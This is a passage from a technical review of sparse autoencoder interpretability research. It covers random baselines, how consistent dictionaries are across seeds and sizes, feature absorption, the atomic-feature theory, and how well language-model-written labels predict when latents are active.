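The paper's significance tests also favour the trained autoencoders more than its summary suggests. Each measure has 30 comparisons, covering two designs, three layers and five baselines, counting the two ways of drawing random weights separately. Trained autoencoders did significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 on one-latent probing and 20 on editing. They did significantly better than the fully frozen baselines in 19 of 24 comparisons on probing and 20 of 24 on editing, but better than the soft-frozen decoder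 in only two of six on probing and none of six on editing.

With three seeds per variant, a real difference can easily miss significance, so these counts may leave some out. They also include some easy wins, because a few baselines failed to train properly, including one on Llama that explained none of the variance.

### How random is a soft-frozen direction?

The soft-frozen decoder produced the closest match on editing, so the comparison depends heavily on how little that decoder can learn. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* argues that it can learn almost nothing about the true features. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the chance that a given feature direction has a similarity of at least 0.8 to any of the 73,728 random starting directions is below 10⁻³¹⁵. The paper concludes that the good scores must come from "vanishingly small adjustments" to random directions.

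The probability is tiny, but the conclusion does not follow from it. Let s be a latent's starting direction and u any direction perpendicular to it, both of length one. The latent may move to

d = 0.8s + 0.6u

because its similarity with s is then exactly 0.8. Its similarity with u is 0.6. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 1/√2304 ≈ 0.02, so the latent can get roughly 29 times closer to a feature than chance would put it. In angles, it can turn by 37 degrees. If the feature's direction is u, adding d to an activation adds a substantial amount of the feature along with a random component. The random component overlaps little with most other directions the model uses, and may therefore do little harm.

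A further experiment varied the limit for BatchTopK at Gemma's layer 12. The table adds the greatest similarity a latent could reach with a direction perpendicular to its start, which is √(1 − τ²) if τ is the limit:

| Minimum similarity to start (τ) | Greatest similarity to a perpendicular direction | Explained variance | Probing, 1 latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
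| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| No limit | 1 | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |

Letting the directions turn by up to 18 degrees (τ = 0.95) raised the editing score from 0.562 to 0.681. Loosening the limit further changed the score too little to distinguish from variation between seeds. Learned directions therefore seem to matter for editing, though directions that only partly match them give most of the benefit. Probing scores show no such trend among the constrained versions, which is expected because probing ignores the decoder.

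The team chose 0.8 after watching an ordinary JumpReLU autoencoder train. After 5 per cent of training, it already explained 80 per cent of the variance, against 86 per cent at the end, and most of its directions were still close to where they had started. This suggests that reconstruction is an unreliable sign that training has finished. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* also reports that, with limited training, reconstruction can look settled while dictionaries from different seeds are hardly more alike than random ones.

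### A failed score or a failed method

Suppose half of an autoencoder's latents match real features, and 90 per cent of those pass some test, along with 87 per cent of the rest. A latent that passes then has a 90/(90 + 87), or 51 per cent, chance of matching a real feature, compared with 50 per cent before the test. Passing is therefore very weak evidence that a latent matches a real feature, even though half of them do.

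Most results from random baselines show that a high score does not prove that a latent is genuine, but they do not show that the latent is an artefact. Heap and colleagues originally called their paper *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* and later gave it a title about metrics. They say explicitly that they are not claiming autoencoders find no more in trained models than in random ones. *Sanity Checks* likewise describes its findings as a critique of evaluation and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

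Researchers need a measure that would detect real features, if present, to show that sparse autoencoders themselves fail. Artificial data provides such a measure, and three sparse autoencoder designs did badly on it. For real models, the closest equivalent is a measure that gives clearly different results for trained and random systems. Several such measures now exist, though each supports a fairly narrow claim.

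One uses only the geometry of the dictionary. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, give each latent a leverage h between 0 and 1, which is high if few other latents point into the same part of the space. For F latents in d dimensions, they compute

ratio = d / (F(F − d)) × (1/h₁ + 1/h₂ + … + 1/h_F − F)

The ratio is 1 if all latents have equal leverage and higher if they don't. Three directions 120 degrees apart in a plane each have leverage 2/3, so the ratio is 2/3 × (4.5 − 3) = 1. If two latents share one direction and a third is perpendicular to them, the leverages are 1/2, 1/2 and 1, and the ratio is 2/3 × (5 − 3) ≈ 1.33.

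Borobia and colleagues applied this to autoencoders that EleutherAI, a research group, had trained with the same recipe on SmolLM2-135M and on a randomised copy. Across ten layers, the ratio was between 1.0038 and 1.0065 for the random model and at least 1.0105 for the trained one. The autoencoders had therefore picked up something that training put into the model. We can't tell from the ratio what that is or whether any latent has a meaning, and only one pair of models has been available for the comparison.

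Stability across seeds is another candidate measure, but the results are mixed. In the GPT-2 comparison by Gerasimov and colleagues, many latents from the trained model reappeared in nearly every new training run, while very few from the random model did. In *What does the Particle Transformer know about QCD?*, Neeraj and Sarkar (2026) found no such clean separation in a model that classifies sprays of particles from simulated collisions. Their control shuffled each of the 128 numbers in the activations independently across particles, which destroys any pattern involving several numbers. Up to 32 per cent of latents from the shuffled data reappeared with another seed, compared with 1 to 9 per cent from the real data, so a stable latent isn't necessarily interesting. The shuffled latents were probably more stable because the individual numbers are the only structure left after shuffling, so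 every run finds them.

Causal tests distinguished real latents from random ones more consistently, once the baseline was strict enough. Neeraj and Sarkar removed each latent's contribution and measured how far the model's class scores moved. When they compared this with removing random directions, between 9 and 63 per cent of ordinary latents passed a test that 5 per cent should pass by chance. Most random directions probably missed the few dimensions that affect the model's output, so this baseline was too weak. The stricter test used random directions that vary in the same way as real activations, as well as latents from the shuffled data. In the last particle layer, 7.5 per cent of the trained model's latents passed, against 0.37 per cent for the shuffled data and 0.27 per cent for an untrained model. The trained model had shown no advantage in reconstruction.

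An astronomy model gave a similar result with more variation. In *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026), directions from all 15 trained dictionaries scored higher in a causal edit than a random direction of equal length, which scored 13.4 per cent. Changing only the seed moved a dictionary's score by up to 18.4 percentage points, so a single autoencoder gives a poor estimate of the advantage over random directions. Stronger edits raised the random direction's score to 48 per cent, so trained and random directions have to be compared at the same edit strength.

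A difference between groups of latents does not show which individual latents are real. Neeraj and Sarkar required a latent to have a causal effect, track a known physical quantity and reappear with another seed. After they corrected for testing thousands of latents, none met all three conditions.

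## Does training again find the same features?

Retraining finds only some of the same features. In published comparisons, between 30 and 92 per cent of an autoencoder's latents had a close match after retraining with a new seed. This share was generally lower for larger dictionaries, and it also depends on what counts as a match. Some researchers conclude that dictionaries are largely arbitrary, while others conclude that they contain a stable core.

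### Matching two dictionaries

Training orders latents arbitrarily, so researchers must match the latents of two dictionaries before comparing them. Most match them by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions. Others match them by how well their activations correlate on the same text, which takes more computation but also works for dictionaries trained on different models, whose directions lie in different spaces.

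Suppose dictionaries A and B have three latents each, with these cosine similarities:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| A2 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| A3 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

If we match each latent in A to its nearest neighbour in B, A1 and A2 both match B1, and two of the three matches pass a threshold of 0.7. The Hungarian algorithm instead uses each latent only once and finds the pairing with the highest total similarity. Here it pairs A1 with B1, A2 with B2 and A3 with B3. Only one of these pairs passes the 0.7 threshold, but two would pass a threshold of 0.6. Some researchers skip the threshold and report the average similarity, which is 0.63 here.

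On real dictionaries, the pairing rule makes little difference. Gerasimov and colleagues got almost the same set of matched latents with both rules. The threshold matters more. Two latents with a cosine of 0.7 are about 46 degrees apart, so they are far from identical. Such a match is still very unlikely to be luck, because in GPT-2's 768 dimensions the best of 16,384 random directions would typically reach a cosine of only about 0.14. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) compared the latents of two different models by how strongly their activity correlated. About 11,000 of 131,072 matched at a correlation of 0.7, and about 27,000 at 0.5.

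### Retraining with a new seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders with 32,768 latents on one layer of Pythia-160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both and changed only the random starting weights. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched those of the same latent in the other autoencoder, with a similarity of at least 0.7. By this standard, the two autoencoders shared 42 per cent of their latents. After seven more runs, about 35 per cent of a typical autoencoder's latents had no match in any of the other eight. Two autoencoders with 131,072 latents, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30 per cent.

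Some of the unmatched latents had good descriptions. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 at predicting where it was active. The latent paired with it in the other run had a similarity to it of only 0.10 and responded to fragments of words. Anyone who had trained only the second autoencoder would probably have missed the first latent. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activations rather than a complete list of the features a model uses.

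Longer training increased the overlap between runs, but some features may still fail to recur. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. About 52 per cent of latents reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, while about 10 per cent were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 per cent. With ten times as much training, the share of unstable latents levelled off at about 8 per cent.

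Two autoencoders can also perform alike without sharing many latents. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison of autoencoders trained on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. On Gemma-2-2B, reconstruction and one-latent probing came close to the reference even with small amounts of data. But by Paulo and Belrose's standard, the BatchTopK autoencoders shared only 2, 17 and 29 per cent of their latents with the reference, respectively. ReLU autoencoders with a larger dictionary shared 28, 41 and 47 per cent.

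The lowest figure is low largely because of the 0.7 threshold. With 5 million tokens, matching by encoder and matching by decoder gave the same partner for 67 per cent of the BatchTopK latents, but the average decoder similarity was only 0.45, so few pairs reached 0.7. These runs also used different amounts of data, so the results don't show how much two full training runs would differ.

The agreement on partners may be partly an artefact of shared starting weights. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, both latents have the same index in their dictionaries. This would be very unlikely unless both runs started from the same random weights. If they did, some pairs may match because neither latent moved far from its start. Paulo and Belrose raise a similar concern about Gemma Scope. Its makers told them that every autoencoder started from the same seed, which may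 explain why another team found matching latents in neighbouring layers.

### Changing the size of the dictionary

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) found that a larger dictionary both adds features missing from a smaller one and divides up some of the same material differently. They took latents from a GPT-2 autoencoder with 1,536 latents and inserted them one at a time into an autoencoder with 768. At a similarity threshold of 0.7, 657 of the larger autoencoder's latents had no match in the smaller one. Inserting these usually improved the reconstruction, which means the smaller dictionary had been missing something. One unmatched latent responded to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller dictionary had similarities of only about 0.3. Inserting latents that did have a match usually made the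 reconstruction worse, because the dictionary then represented the same information twice. For Gemma Scope, Leask and colleagues used a threshold of 0.4, so a threshold that suits one set of autoencoders may not suit another.

They then tested whether latents break into smaller parts by training a second autoencoder on the 49,152 decoder directions of the first. It rebuilt each direction from about four of its own 2,304 latents. The direction for "Albert Einstein" broke into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent for guessing. But the parts explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions, and the experiment does not show that GPT-2 itself builds "Einstein" out of them.

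A sparsity penalty can lead a large dictionary to combine features. For example, six latents can describe every combination of three colours and three shapes, with two active each time, such as "blue" and "square". Nine latents, one for each combination, can do it with one active each time. The penalty favours the nine if the dictionary has room for them, although they contain no new information.

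A related effect is feature splitting, in which one latent in a small dictionary becomes several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a Gemma Scope autoencoder with one latent for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for those that start with a capital "L". This need not be a problem, since an analyst can find both and treat them as a group.

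Absorption is harder to notice. In another autoencoder from the same collection, latent 6510 looked like a detector for words that start with S, but it was inactive on "short". A latent for the word "short" was active instead and contained a little of the "starts with S" direction. This latent was only about a fifth as similar to that direction as latent 6510 was, but it was about five times as active, so it added roughly the same amount. When Chanin and colleagues removed that component, ablating the "short" latent no longer had much effect on the model's answer about the first letter.

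Comparing decoder directions can miss absorption. In a toy example by Chanin and colleagues, a general feature was present in 25 per cent of inputs and a specific one in 5 per cent, always together with the general one. The autoencoder learned the general feature's direction exactly, but that latent was inactive whenever the specific feature was present, a fifth of the time it should have been active. Two dictionaries could therefore have latents with identical directions that are active on different inputs.

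### Choosing the wrong L0

A wrong value for L0, the average number of active latents, can change what the latents represent, although researchers often treat the choice as a matter of taste. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show this in *Sparse but Wrong*, using generated data with five features, each present 40 per cent of the time, so that two were present on average. One feature tended to appear with each of the other four. An autoencoder with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. They then started another autoencoder at the correct answer but set its L0 to 1.8. Training moved it away from that answer, and the latents for the other four features each picked up part of the feature that tended to appear with them.

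Minimizing reconstruction error favors this mistake. In a larger example with a true L0 of 11, an autoencoder trained with an L0 of 5 had a squared error of 2.73, while the correct dictionary, limited to the same L0, had an error of 4.88. An L0 that was too high also led to mixing, though many latents stayed correct. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest choosing the L0 at which the decoder directions are least similar to each other. This was the true L0 in the toy data, and it coincided with the best probing results in Gemma-2-2B. They also conclude that most commonly used autoencoders have too low an L0.

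### The atomic theory

Peng and colleagues argue that a single correct dictionary may exist after all, and that autoencoders recover its most common entries first. They start from an exact version of the linear representation hypothesis:

f(x) = A·z(x)

Here f(x) is the model's activation for input x. A contains M directions, which they call atoms, and z(x) gives the strength of each atom. No strength is negative, and at most K of them are above zero for any input. M can be far larger than the number of dimensions. The directions must also satisfy

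‖A·v‖ ≥ γ‖v‖

for some fixed γ above zero and every list v with at most 2K nonzero entries. Two different codes with K active atoms each differ in at most 2K places, so this condition prevents them from producing the same activation. The three directions 120 degrees apart fail it for K = 2, because v = (1, 1, 1) gives zero.

Their uniqueness theorem concerns rival dictionaries that also reproduce every activation exactly. Suppose a rival has m latents, with at most k active at once, and satisfies the same kind of condition. It must be identical to A, apart from the order of its latents, in any of these cases:

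- It has the same size and the same number of active latents (m = M and k = K).
- It uses fewer active latents (k < K).
- It is smaller and uses less than twice as many active latents (m < M and k < 2K).

A smaller dictionary can therefore be exact only if some inputs need at least twice as many active latents. The theorem does not rule out larger dictionaries that use K or more active latents.

The nine latents for coloured shapes use one active latent where the atoms use two, but they don't contradict the theorem, because it also assumes that every combination of K atoms occurs, with strengths that vary freely. In the example, red and blue never occur together. And if the strengths of "blue" and "square" varied independently, a single "blue square" latent could match only one ratio between them. This is a demanding assumption, because many concepts exclude each other, so text may often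 resemble the coloured shapes.

Real autoencoders are smaller than the full list of atoms and reconstruct activations only approximately. The recovery principle covers this case. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs in which atom i is present, and number the atoms from most to least common. An autoencoder with m latents leaves a tail of rarer atoms whose shares add up to

T(m) = pₘ₊₁ + pₘ₊₂ + … + p_M

If the autoencoder allows K active latents and its error is within a constant factor of the best possible, it recovers every atom for which

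pᵢ ≥ C·T(m)

The constant C does not depend on m or M. As the dictionary grows, the tail shrinks and rarer atoms qualify. The principle also assumes that no atom's presence guarantees another's, since no method could separate two atoms that always occur together.

If pᵢ is proportional to 1/i², the tail is roughly proportional to 1/m, so the guarantee covers about the first √(m/C) atoms. Increasing the dictionary from 4,096 to 131,072 latents, a factor of 32, multiplies that number by only about 5.7. The guaranteed share of the dictionary therefore shrinks as the dictionary grows, although Peng and colleagues recovered far more atoms in simulations than the theorem guarantees.

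A third theorem covers atoms that form families, such as "pet", "dog" and "cat". An autoencoder with room for one latent learns a blend that is active for all pets. One with room for two learns "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", and loses the general latent. The general latent returns when there is room for three. On this account, splitting goes away once the dictionary is large enough. Peng and colleagues verified their theorems in the proof checker Lean, so any dispute is about whether the assumptions describe real models.

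### Testing the theory

Peng and colleagues ran the tests on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers. They trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents on about 90 million texts. If small dictionaries contain the most common atoms, their latents should also appear in larger ones. For autoencoders with 4,096 latents, 73 per cent of the directions in one model and 69 per cent in the other had a match at 0.7 in all five larger dictionaries. Matching by activity gave 60 and 66 per cent.

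Dictionaries trained on different data should also share the atoms that are common in both. Peng and colleagues split their data by whether it came from Wikipedia, and also at random, and trained autoencoders with 16,384 latents on each part. Between 26 and 59 per cent of directions matched across pairs of datasets, compared with at most 15 per cent of principal components (median 1 per cent). This is stronger evidence than agreement between seeds, because the data changed as well. But principal components are a weak baseline, since components with similar variance can rotate freely when the data change a little. Autoencoders trained on shuffled activations would have been a stricter baseline.

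The test on families used the first letters of words. In the 512-latent dictionary, the best latent for "starts with a" detected 96 per cent of words that start with "ab" and 88 per cent of those that start with "ap". The best latent detected only 24 and 34 per cent in the 2,048-latent dictionary, but 95 and 93 per cent in the 131,072-latent one. The general latent had disappeared and returned, as the theory predicts. But the dip did not appear when Peng and colleagues gave the smaller dictionaries as many active latents as the largest. Too few active latents (a low L0) may therefore cause more splitting than dictionary size does, which fits the toy-model results of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso.

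### Do the two bodies of evidence conflict?

The measurements conflict much less than the conclusions. Peng and colleagues also retrained some of their autoencoders with a new seed and got results consistent with the earlier ones. All the figures below use a threshold of 0.7, and the counts for the language models are approximate.

| Activations | Latents | Share matched in another run | Number matched |
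|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini embedding model | 512 | 92% | 470 |
| Gemini embedding model | 4,096 | 87% | 3,564 |
| GPT-2 | 16,384 | 75% | 12,300 |
| Gemini embedding model | 32,768 | 54% | 17,856 |
| Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 42% | 13,800 |
| Llama 3 8B | 131,072 | 30% | 39,000 |

As autoencoders grow, the share of latents that match falls, but the number that match generally rises. This is how Paulo and Belrose could report that autoencoders diverge as they grow, while Peng and colleagues reported that larger ones contain more stable features. The rows also differ in model, layer, L0 and amount of training, so size may not explain the whole trend. The two rows with 32,768 latents are the closest comparison between an embedding model and a language model. The embedding model had a higher share of matched latents, but Paulo and Belrose required the encoder to match as well as the decoder, which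 lowers their figure.

Nobody has yet run the full set of atomic-theory tests on the layers of a language model. An embedding summarises a whole text, while an activation inside a language model belongs to one token and helps predict the next token. The activation may contain many more features for spelling, position or grammar. Peng and colleagues call testing these layers the natural next step.

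Common latents are more stable than rare ones in both settings. In the larger dictionaries of Peng and colleagues, a latent's frequency predicted well whether it persisted. In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) found that matched latents on Pythia-160M had an average similarity of 0.51 in the rarest group and 0.96 in the most common. The recovery principle predicts this pattern but also makes the theory hard to refute. The principle guarantees nothing about rare atoms and gives no value for C, so it is compatible with almost any amount of instability among rare latents.

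Gerasimov and colleagues offer a more specific explanation for part of the instability. When several features lie in the same plane, many pairs of directions span that plane, and training may find a different pair with each seed. In artificial data with 80 ordinary features and 20 confined to a plane, training recovered the 80 almost every time but the 20 only about a quarter of the time. On GPT-2, the unstable latents together covered much the same part of the activation space in each run. But that part was large, with an effective dimension of around 60 per cent of the total, so the overlap is fairly weak evidence that GPT-2 has planes like the one in the artificial data.

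Unstable latents also affect the model's predictions less on average. When Gerasimov and colleagues removed them from the reconstruction, GPT-2's predictions got only slightly worse, while removing a quarter as many stable latents did much more damage. They chose that ratio because stable latents are active more often. This result is more reassuring for a general account of the model than for a search for rare behaviours, because a latent with a small average effect can still matter in the few cases where it is active.

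The choice of L0, the number of active latents, also affects the comparison. In the embedding model from Google, raising L0 from 32 to 128 left 72 per cent of the directions in a 4,096-latent dictionary matched, fewer than after a change of seed. On GPT-2, raising it from 32 to 80 reduced the share of very stable latents from 62 to 50 per cent. Stability alone doesn't justify choosing the lower value, because too low an L0 produced the mixed latents in the toy data.

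### Making dictionaries more consistent

Song and colleagues argue that researchers should report consistency between runs as a standard measure of quality. Their score is the mean correlation coefficient again, with the dictionary from a second run in place of the true features. TopK autoencoders with 16,384 latents on Pythia-160M reached about 0.80. This average does not give the share of latents that matched. If half the pairs had a similarity of 1 and half had 0.6, the average would also be 0.80, but only half would pass a threshold of 0.7. The figure is also close to a best case, because they chose each design's settings to maximise consistency. Similarity between directions does seem to track meaning, though. When a language model rated how similar the descriptions of matched latents were, on a scale from 1 to 10, the average rating rose from 1.7 for pairs with the least similar directions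 to 8.3 for pairs with the most similar.

Results differ on which design is most consistent. Song and colleagues found TopK more consistent than the original ReLU version, partly because the ReLU dictionaries contained many rarely active latents. Paulo and Belrose found ReLU more consistent. So did Gerasimov and colleagues, who classed 81 per cent of ReLU latents as very stable, against 52 per cent for TopK, but their ReLU autoencoders explained less of the variance (83 per cent against 89).

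Some researchers object that too much emphasis on stability could discourage exploration. Song and colleagues accept that a single run is fine for generating ideas, but want claims about causes or safety to be supported by measured stability. Combining runs is one way to improve stability. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of several autoencoders, kept those that reappeared most often and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It was more stable than an ordinary dictionary and reconstructed activations almost as well.

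Another way to make features more stable is to restrict which directions the autoencoder can learn. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) does this for vision models, where small changes to the training images can lead to a very different dictionary. Each direction has to be a weighted average of activations from real data, with weights that are not negative and add up to 1. If the only activations were (4, 0) and (0, 4), a direction could be (2, 2) or (3, 1) but not (5, −1). The restriction can be added to TopK or JumpReLU autoencoders and makes them more stable. However, it also gives them less freedom to fit the activations, and they cannot learn a feature whose direction lies outside the permitted region.

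### Why recurrence is not enough

A method can return the same directions every time without finding the model's features. An autoencoder would return the same dictionary on every run if its decoder directions always started at the same values and training never changed them. Principal component analysis normally gives the same components when repeated on the same data. In both cases the agreement comes from the method, so it is no evidence that the model uses those directions.

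Sparse autoencoders trained from different seeds can also agree without having found real features. When L0 was too low, errors in the toy data followed the correlations between features. Those correlations are the same for every seed, so different runs can make the same errors. In the particle-physics model, latents learned from shuffled activations reappeared more often than latents learned from real activations. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore treat recurrence as evidence about the dictionary and ask for separate tests of what a latent means.

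Failure to recur doesn't prove that a feature is spurious either. Song and colleagues trained autoencoders with 160 latents on artificial data with 80 features. The learned dictionaries had an average similarity of 0.95 to the true features, but only 0.77 to each other. Because there were more latents than features, several latents could fit the same feature, and different runs learned different ones.

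## Do written descriptions predict when a feature is active?

Even a latent that reappears with every seed needs a label before it can support a claim such as "latent 812 represents sarcasm". Language models now write most of these labels, and other language models score them. The standard tests compare passages that activate a latent with randomly chosen ones. Many labels do fairly well on these tests, but they do worse when the latent is rarely active or when the comparison passages resemble those that activate it.

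### How labelling and scoring work

1. The analyst runs a large body of text through the model and records where the latent is active.
2. A language model, the explainer, reads some of the active passages and writes a short label.
3. A second language model, the scorer, reads the label and some new passages, and predicts where the latent is active.
4. The analyst compares the predictions with the latent's real activity.

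Simulation is the oldest version of step 3. The scorer predicts how active the latent is on each token, and the score is the correlation between its predictions and the true values. For example, if the true values for five tokens are 0, 0, 8, 2 and 0, and the scorer predicts 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0, the correlation is 0.97. Simulation takes a lot of compute, and high scores are rare. Feldhus and Kopf report that in OpenAI's 2023 work on GPT-2 XL, only about 1,000 of 307,200 neurons scored 0.8 or more.

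In detection, the scorer gives a yes-or-no answer instead of numbers, judging whether the latent is active anywhere in a passage. In fuzzing, some tokens in the passage are highlighted, and the scorer judges whether the latent is active on those tokens. If a latent responds only to the word "teaspoon", the label "recipes" might score well on detection and badly on fuzzing. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) treat that pattern as a sign that the explainer identified the context but missed the token. Their software also compares labels from three explainers, because a low score can mean either that the label is bad or that the latent has no clear pattern to describe.

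*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports a median accuracy of 0.75 for detection and 0.76 for fuzzing, where guessing gives 0.5. On average, predictions based on the labels found 64 per cent of the active cases, and 85 per cent of the cases predicted to be active were active. The predictions missed many weaker activations because the labels were based mainly on the strongest ones. Good scores are also weak evidence of what the model has learned, since some partly random autoencoders in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* scored almost as well as trained ones.

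### Rare latents and balanced tests

Detection tests usually contain similar numbers of active and inactive passages, but most latents are inactive on nearly all text. Suppose a label catches 90 per cent of active passages and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the others:

| | Balanced test | Latent active on 1 passage in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Active passages | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Inactive passages | 1,000 | 999,000 |
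| Correctly flagged | 900 | 900 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 99,900 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Share of flagged passages that are active | 90% | 0.9% |

In ordinary text, more than 99 per cent of the passages this label flagged would not activate the latent. Accuracy doesn't reveal the problem, because a label that never flagged anything would be 99.9 per cent accurate on the same text.

Small tests with equal numbers of active and inactive passages can't measure a label's false-alarm rate precisely enough. A label that wrongly flags 1 per cent of inactive passages has a 61 per cent chance of flagging none of the 50 inactive passages in a test. But if the feature is active in about 1 in 1,000 passages of ordinary text and the label catches 90 per cent of those, only about 8 per cent of the passages it flags would be active.

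*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tested 18 measures of how well a label fits a neuron by making correct labels too narrow or too broad and checking whether the score fell. Only five, including correlation and F1, passed both tests. Suppose a label is exactly right for a latent that is active on 1,000 of a million passages, and someone broadens it to cover 1,000 inactive passages as well. The latent is inactive on half the passages the label now covers, so F1 falls from 1 to 0.67, but the average of the accuracies on active and inactive passages falls only to 0.9995.

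### Labels that are too broad

Random passages rarely come close to what a latent responds to, so they seldom expose a label that is too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a latent that responded to "don't stop" or "can't stop", but a description covering every "stop" still got a high score. *SAGE* (2025) reports a latent with the published label "English negative contractions using 'n't'" that responded to "can't" but not to "won't" or "don't". *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives a more extreme case, a latent labelled as web development instructions. Text written to fit that label did not activate it at all, and the proposed replacement label was about the programming language Dart. The examples from *SAGE* and *SAEExplainer* were chosen by developers of rival labelling methods, so they show that labels can be wrong in these ways but not how often.

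*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) informally checked how well labels predict when latents are active. Language models turned the labels of some latents into search patterns, which the researchers compared with the latents' actual activity. About half the labels were almost perfect, with F1 above 0.995, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees. Search patterns suit labels about particular words, so labels for abstract concepts may do worse.

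*Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) tests descriptions on sentences that don't activate a feature but closely resemble ones that do, and reports that these sentences expose wrong descriptions more effectively.

### Latents that stay silent

A label can also fail because the latent is inactive on text that seems to fit it. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested this without labels in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. For each latent, they gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 passages on which it was active and asked for ten new ones of the same kind. The latent's sensitivity is the share of new passages that activate it. In early trials, adding a written label to the prompt made the new passages less likely to activate the latent, probably because some labels were too general.

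Most latents were active on most of the new passages. In Gemma Scope, average sensitivity, the share of new passages on which a latent was active, was 0.92 to 0.94 for dictionaries with about 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with about a million. The share of passages that failed to activate the latent therefore roughly doubled. Larger dictionaries also had lower sensitivity in all seven designs tested on smaller autoencoders, including Matryoshka. Of 1,347 latents with description scores of at least 0.9, 82 were active on half the new passages or fewer, including 23 that were active on a fifth or fewer.

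The failures do not seem to come from flaws in the new passages. In a blind comparison with a latent's real examples, people rated 79 per cent of the failed passages "indistinguishable", against 83 per cent of genuine active passages. The latent might still have a narrower trigger that nobody noticed, but then a label based on the visible pattern would fail too. The averages exclude latents that were too rare or that often became inactive when Tian and colleagues shortened the passages. This removed 51 per cent of latents at the smaller size and 79 per cent at the larger, so the results provide little evidence about rare latents.

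*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traced some of the missed activations to the TopK rule, which keeps only the k latents with the highest values. Suppose k is 2 and three latents have values of 5.0, 3.1 and 3.0. If a paraphrase changes the last two values to 3.0 and 3.1, the rule switches off the second latent, although its value fell by only 0.1.

They trained autoencoders on GPT-2 with three dictionary sizes and three values of k, then tested latents that were active on 0.5 to 5 per cent of inputs. These latents stayed active on about 65 per cent of paraphrases when k was 32, 59 per cent when k was 64, and 50 per cent when k was 128. Dictionary size changed the average by about two percentage points. Latents closest to the cutoff became inactive 94 per cent of the time, and those farthest from it 0.6 per cent of the time.

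Tian and colleagues found the opposite, that sensitivity fell with dictionary size and rose with the number of active latents. Several differences between the studies could explain this. Tian and colleagues averaged over all the latents they kept, whereas the decline that Huang and colleagues found was concentrated in the rarer ones. Allowing more active latents also lets in weaker ones, which are more easily displaced from the active set. And Huang and colleagues measured sensitivity on the average activation of a whole text, while analysts usually look at latents one token at a time.

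Huang and colleagues then added a training penalty that keeps active latents above their closest competitors when the wording changes. On new texts, the sensitivity of the rarer latents in GPT-2 rose from 0.467 to 0.555. In an initial check on other models, it rose by 1.7 percentage points in Qwen and fell by 0.8 in Gemma, so the cutoff may matter much less in some models. Some of these latents may represent the wording itself, in which case they should stop activating when it changes.

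*Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) reports that, in artificial data, some latents that were active for one feature alone became inactive when a second feature was also present, while few unexpected latents became active.

### Are there latents for reasoning?

Abstract labels are especially hard to check because texts that share an abstract property also tend to share certain words. Several studies had identified "reasoning" latents by comparing step-by-step reasoning with other text and choosing the latents whose activity differed most. But step-by-step reasoning is full of words such as "wait" and "therefore", so the activity of a latent for one of those words would also differ greatly. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish latents for reasoning from latents for such words.

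They first explain why an autoencoder might learn latents for wording. In their simplified model, reasoning text adds a fixed cue to the activation along one direction and varying content spread over many perpendicular directions, with each part having a length of about 1. An L1 penalty with λ = 0.2 moves each value towards zero by 0.1, so the cue keeps a value of 0.9. If the content is spread over 400 directions, each of its values is typically about 1/√400 = 0.05, so the penalty sets about 95 per cent of them to zero and the autoencoder loses most of the content. A trained dictionary might find directions that suit the content better, so this is a reason for cues to have an advantage but not proof that autoencoders always favour them.

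Ma and colleagues tested 22 configurations of model, layer and reasoning dataset, using six models in all. In each configuration, they took the 100 latents whose activity differed most between reasoning text and general web text. For each latent, they then inserted a few of the tokens or short phrases that most strongly activated it into the web text. Between 45 and 90 per cent of the latents became significantly more active.

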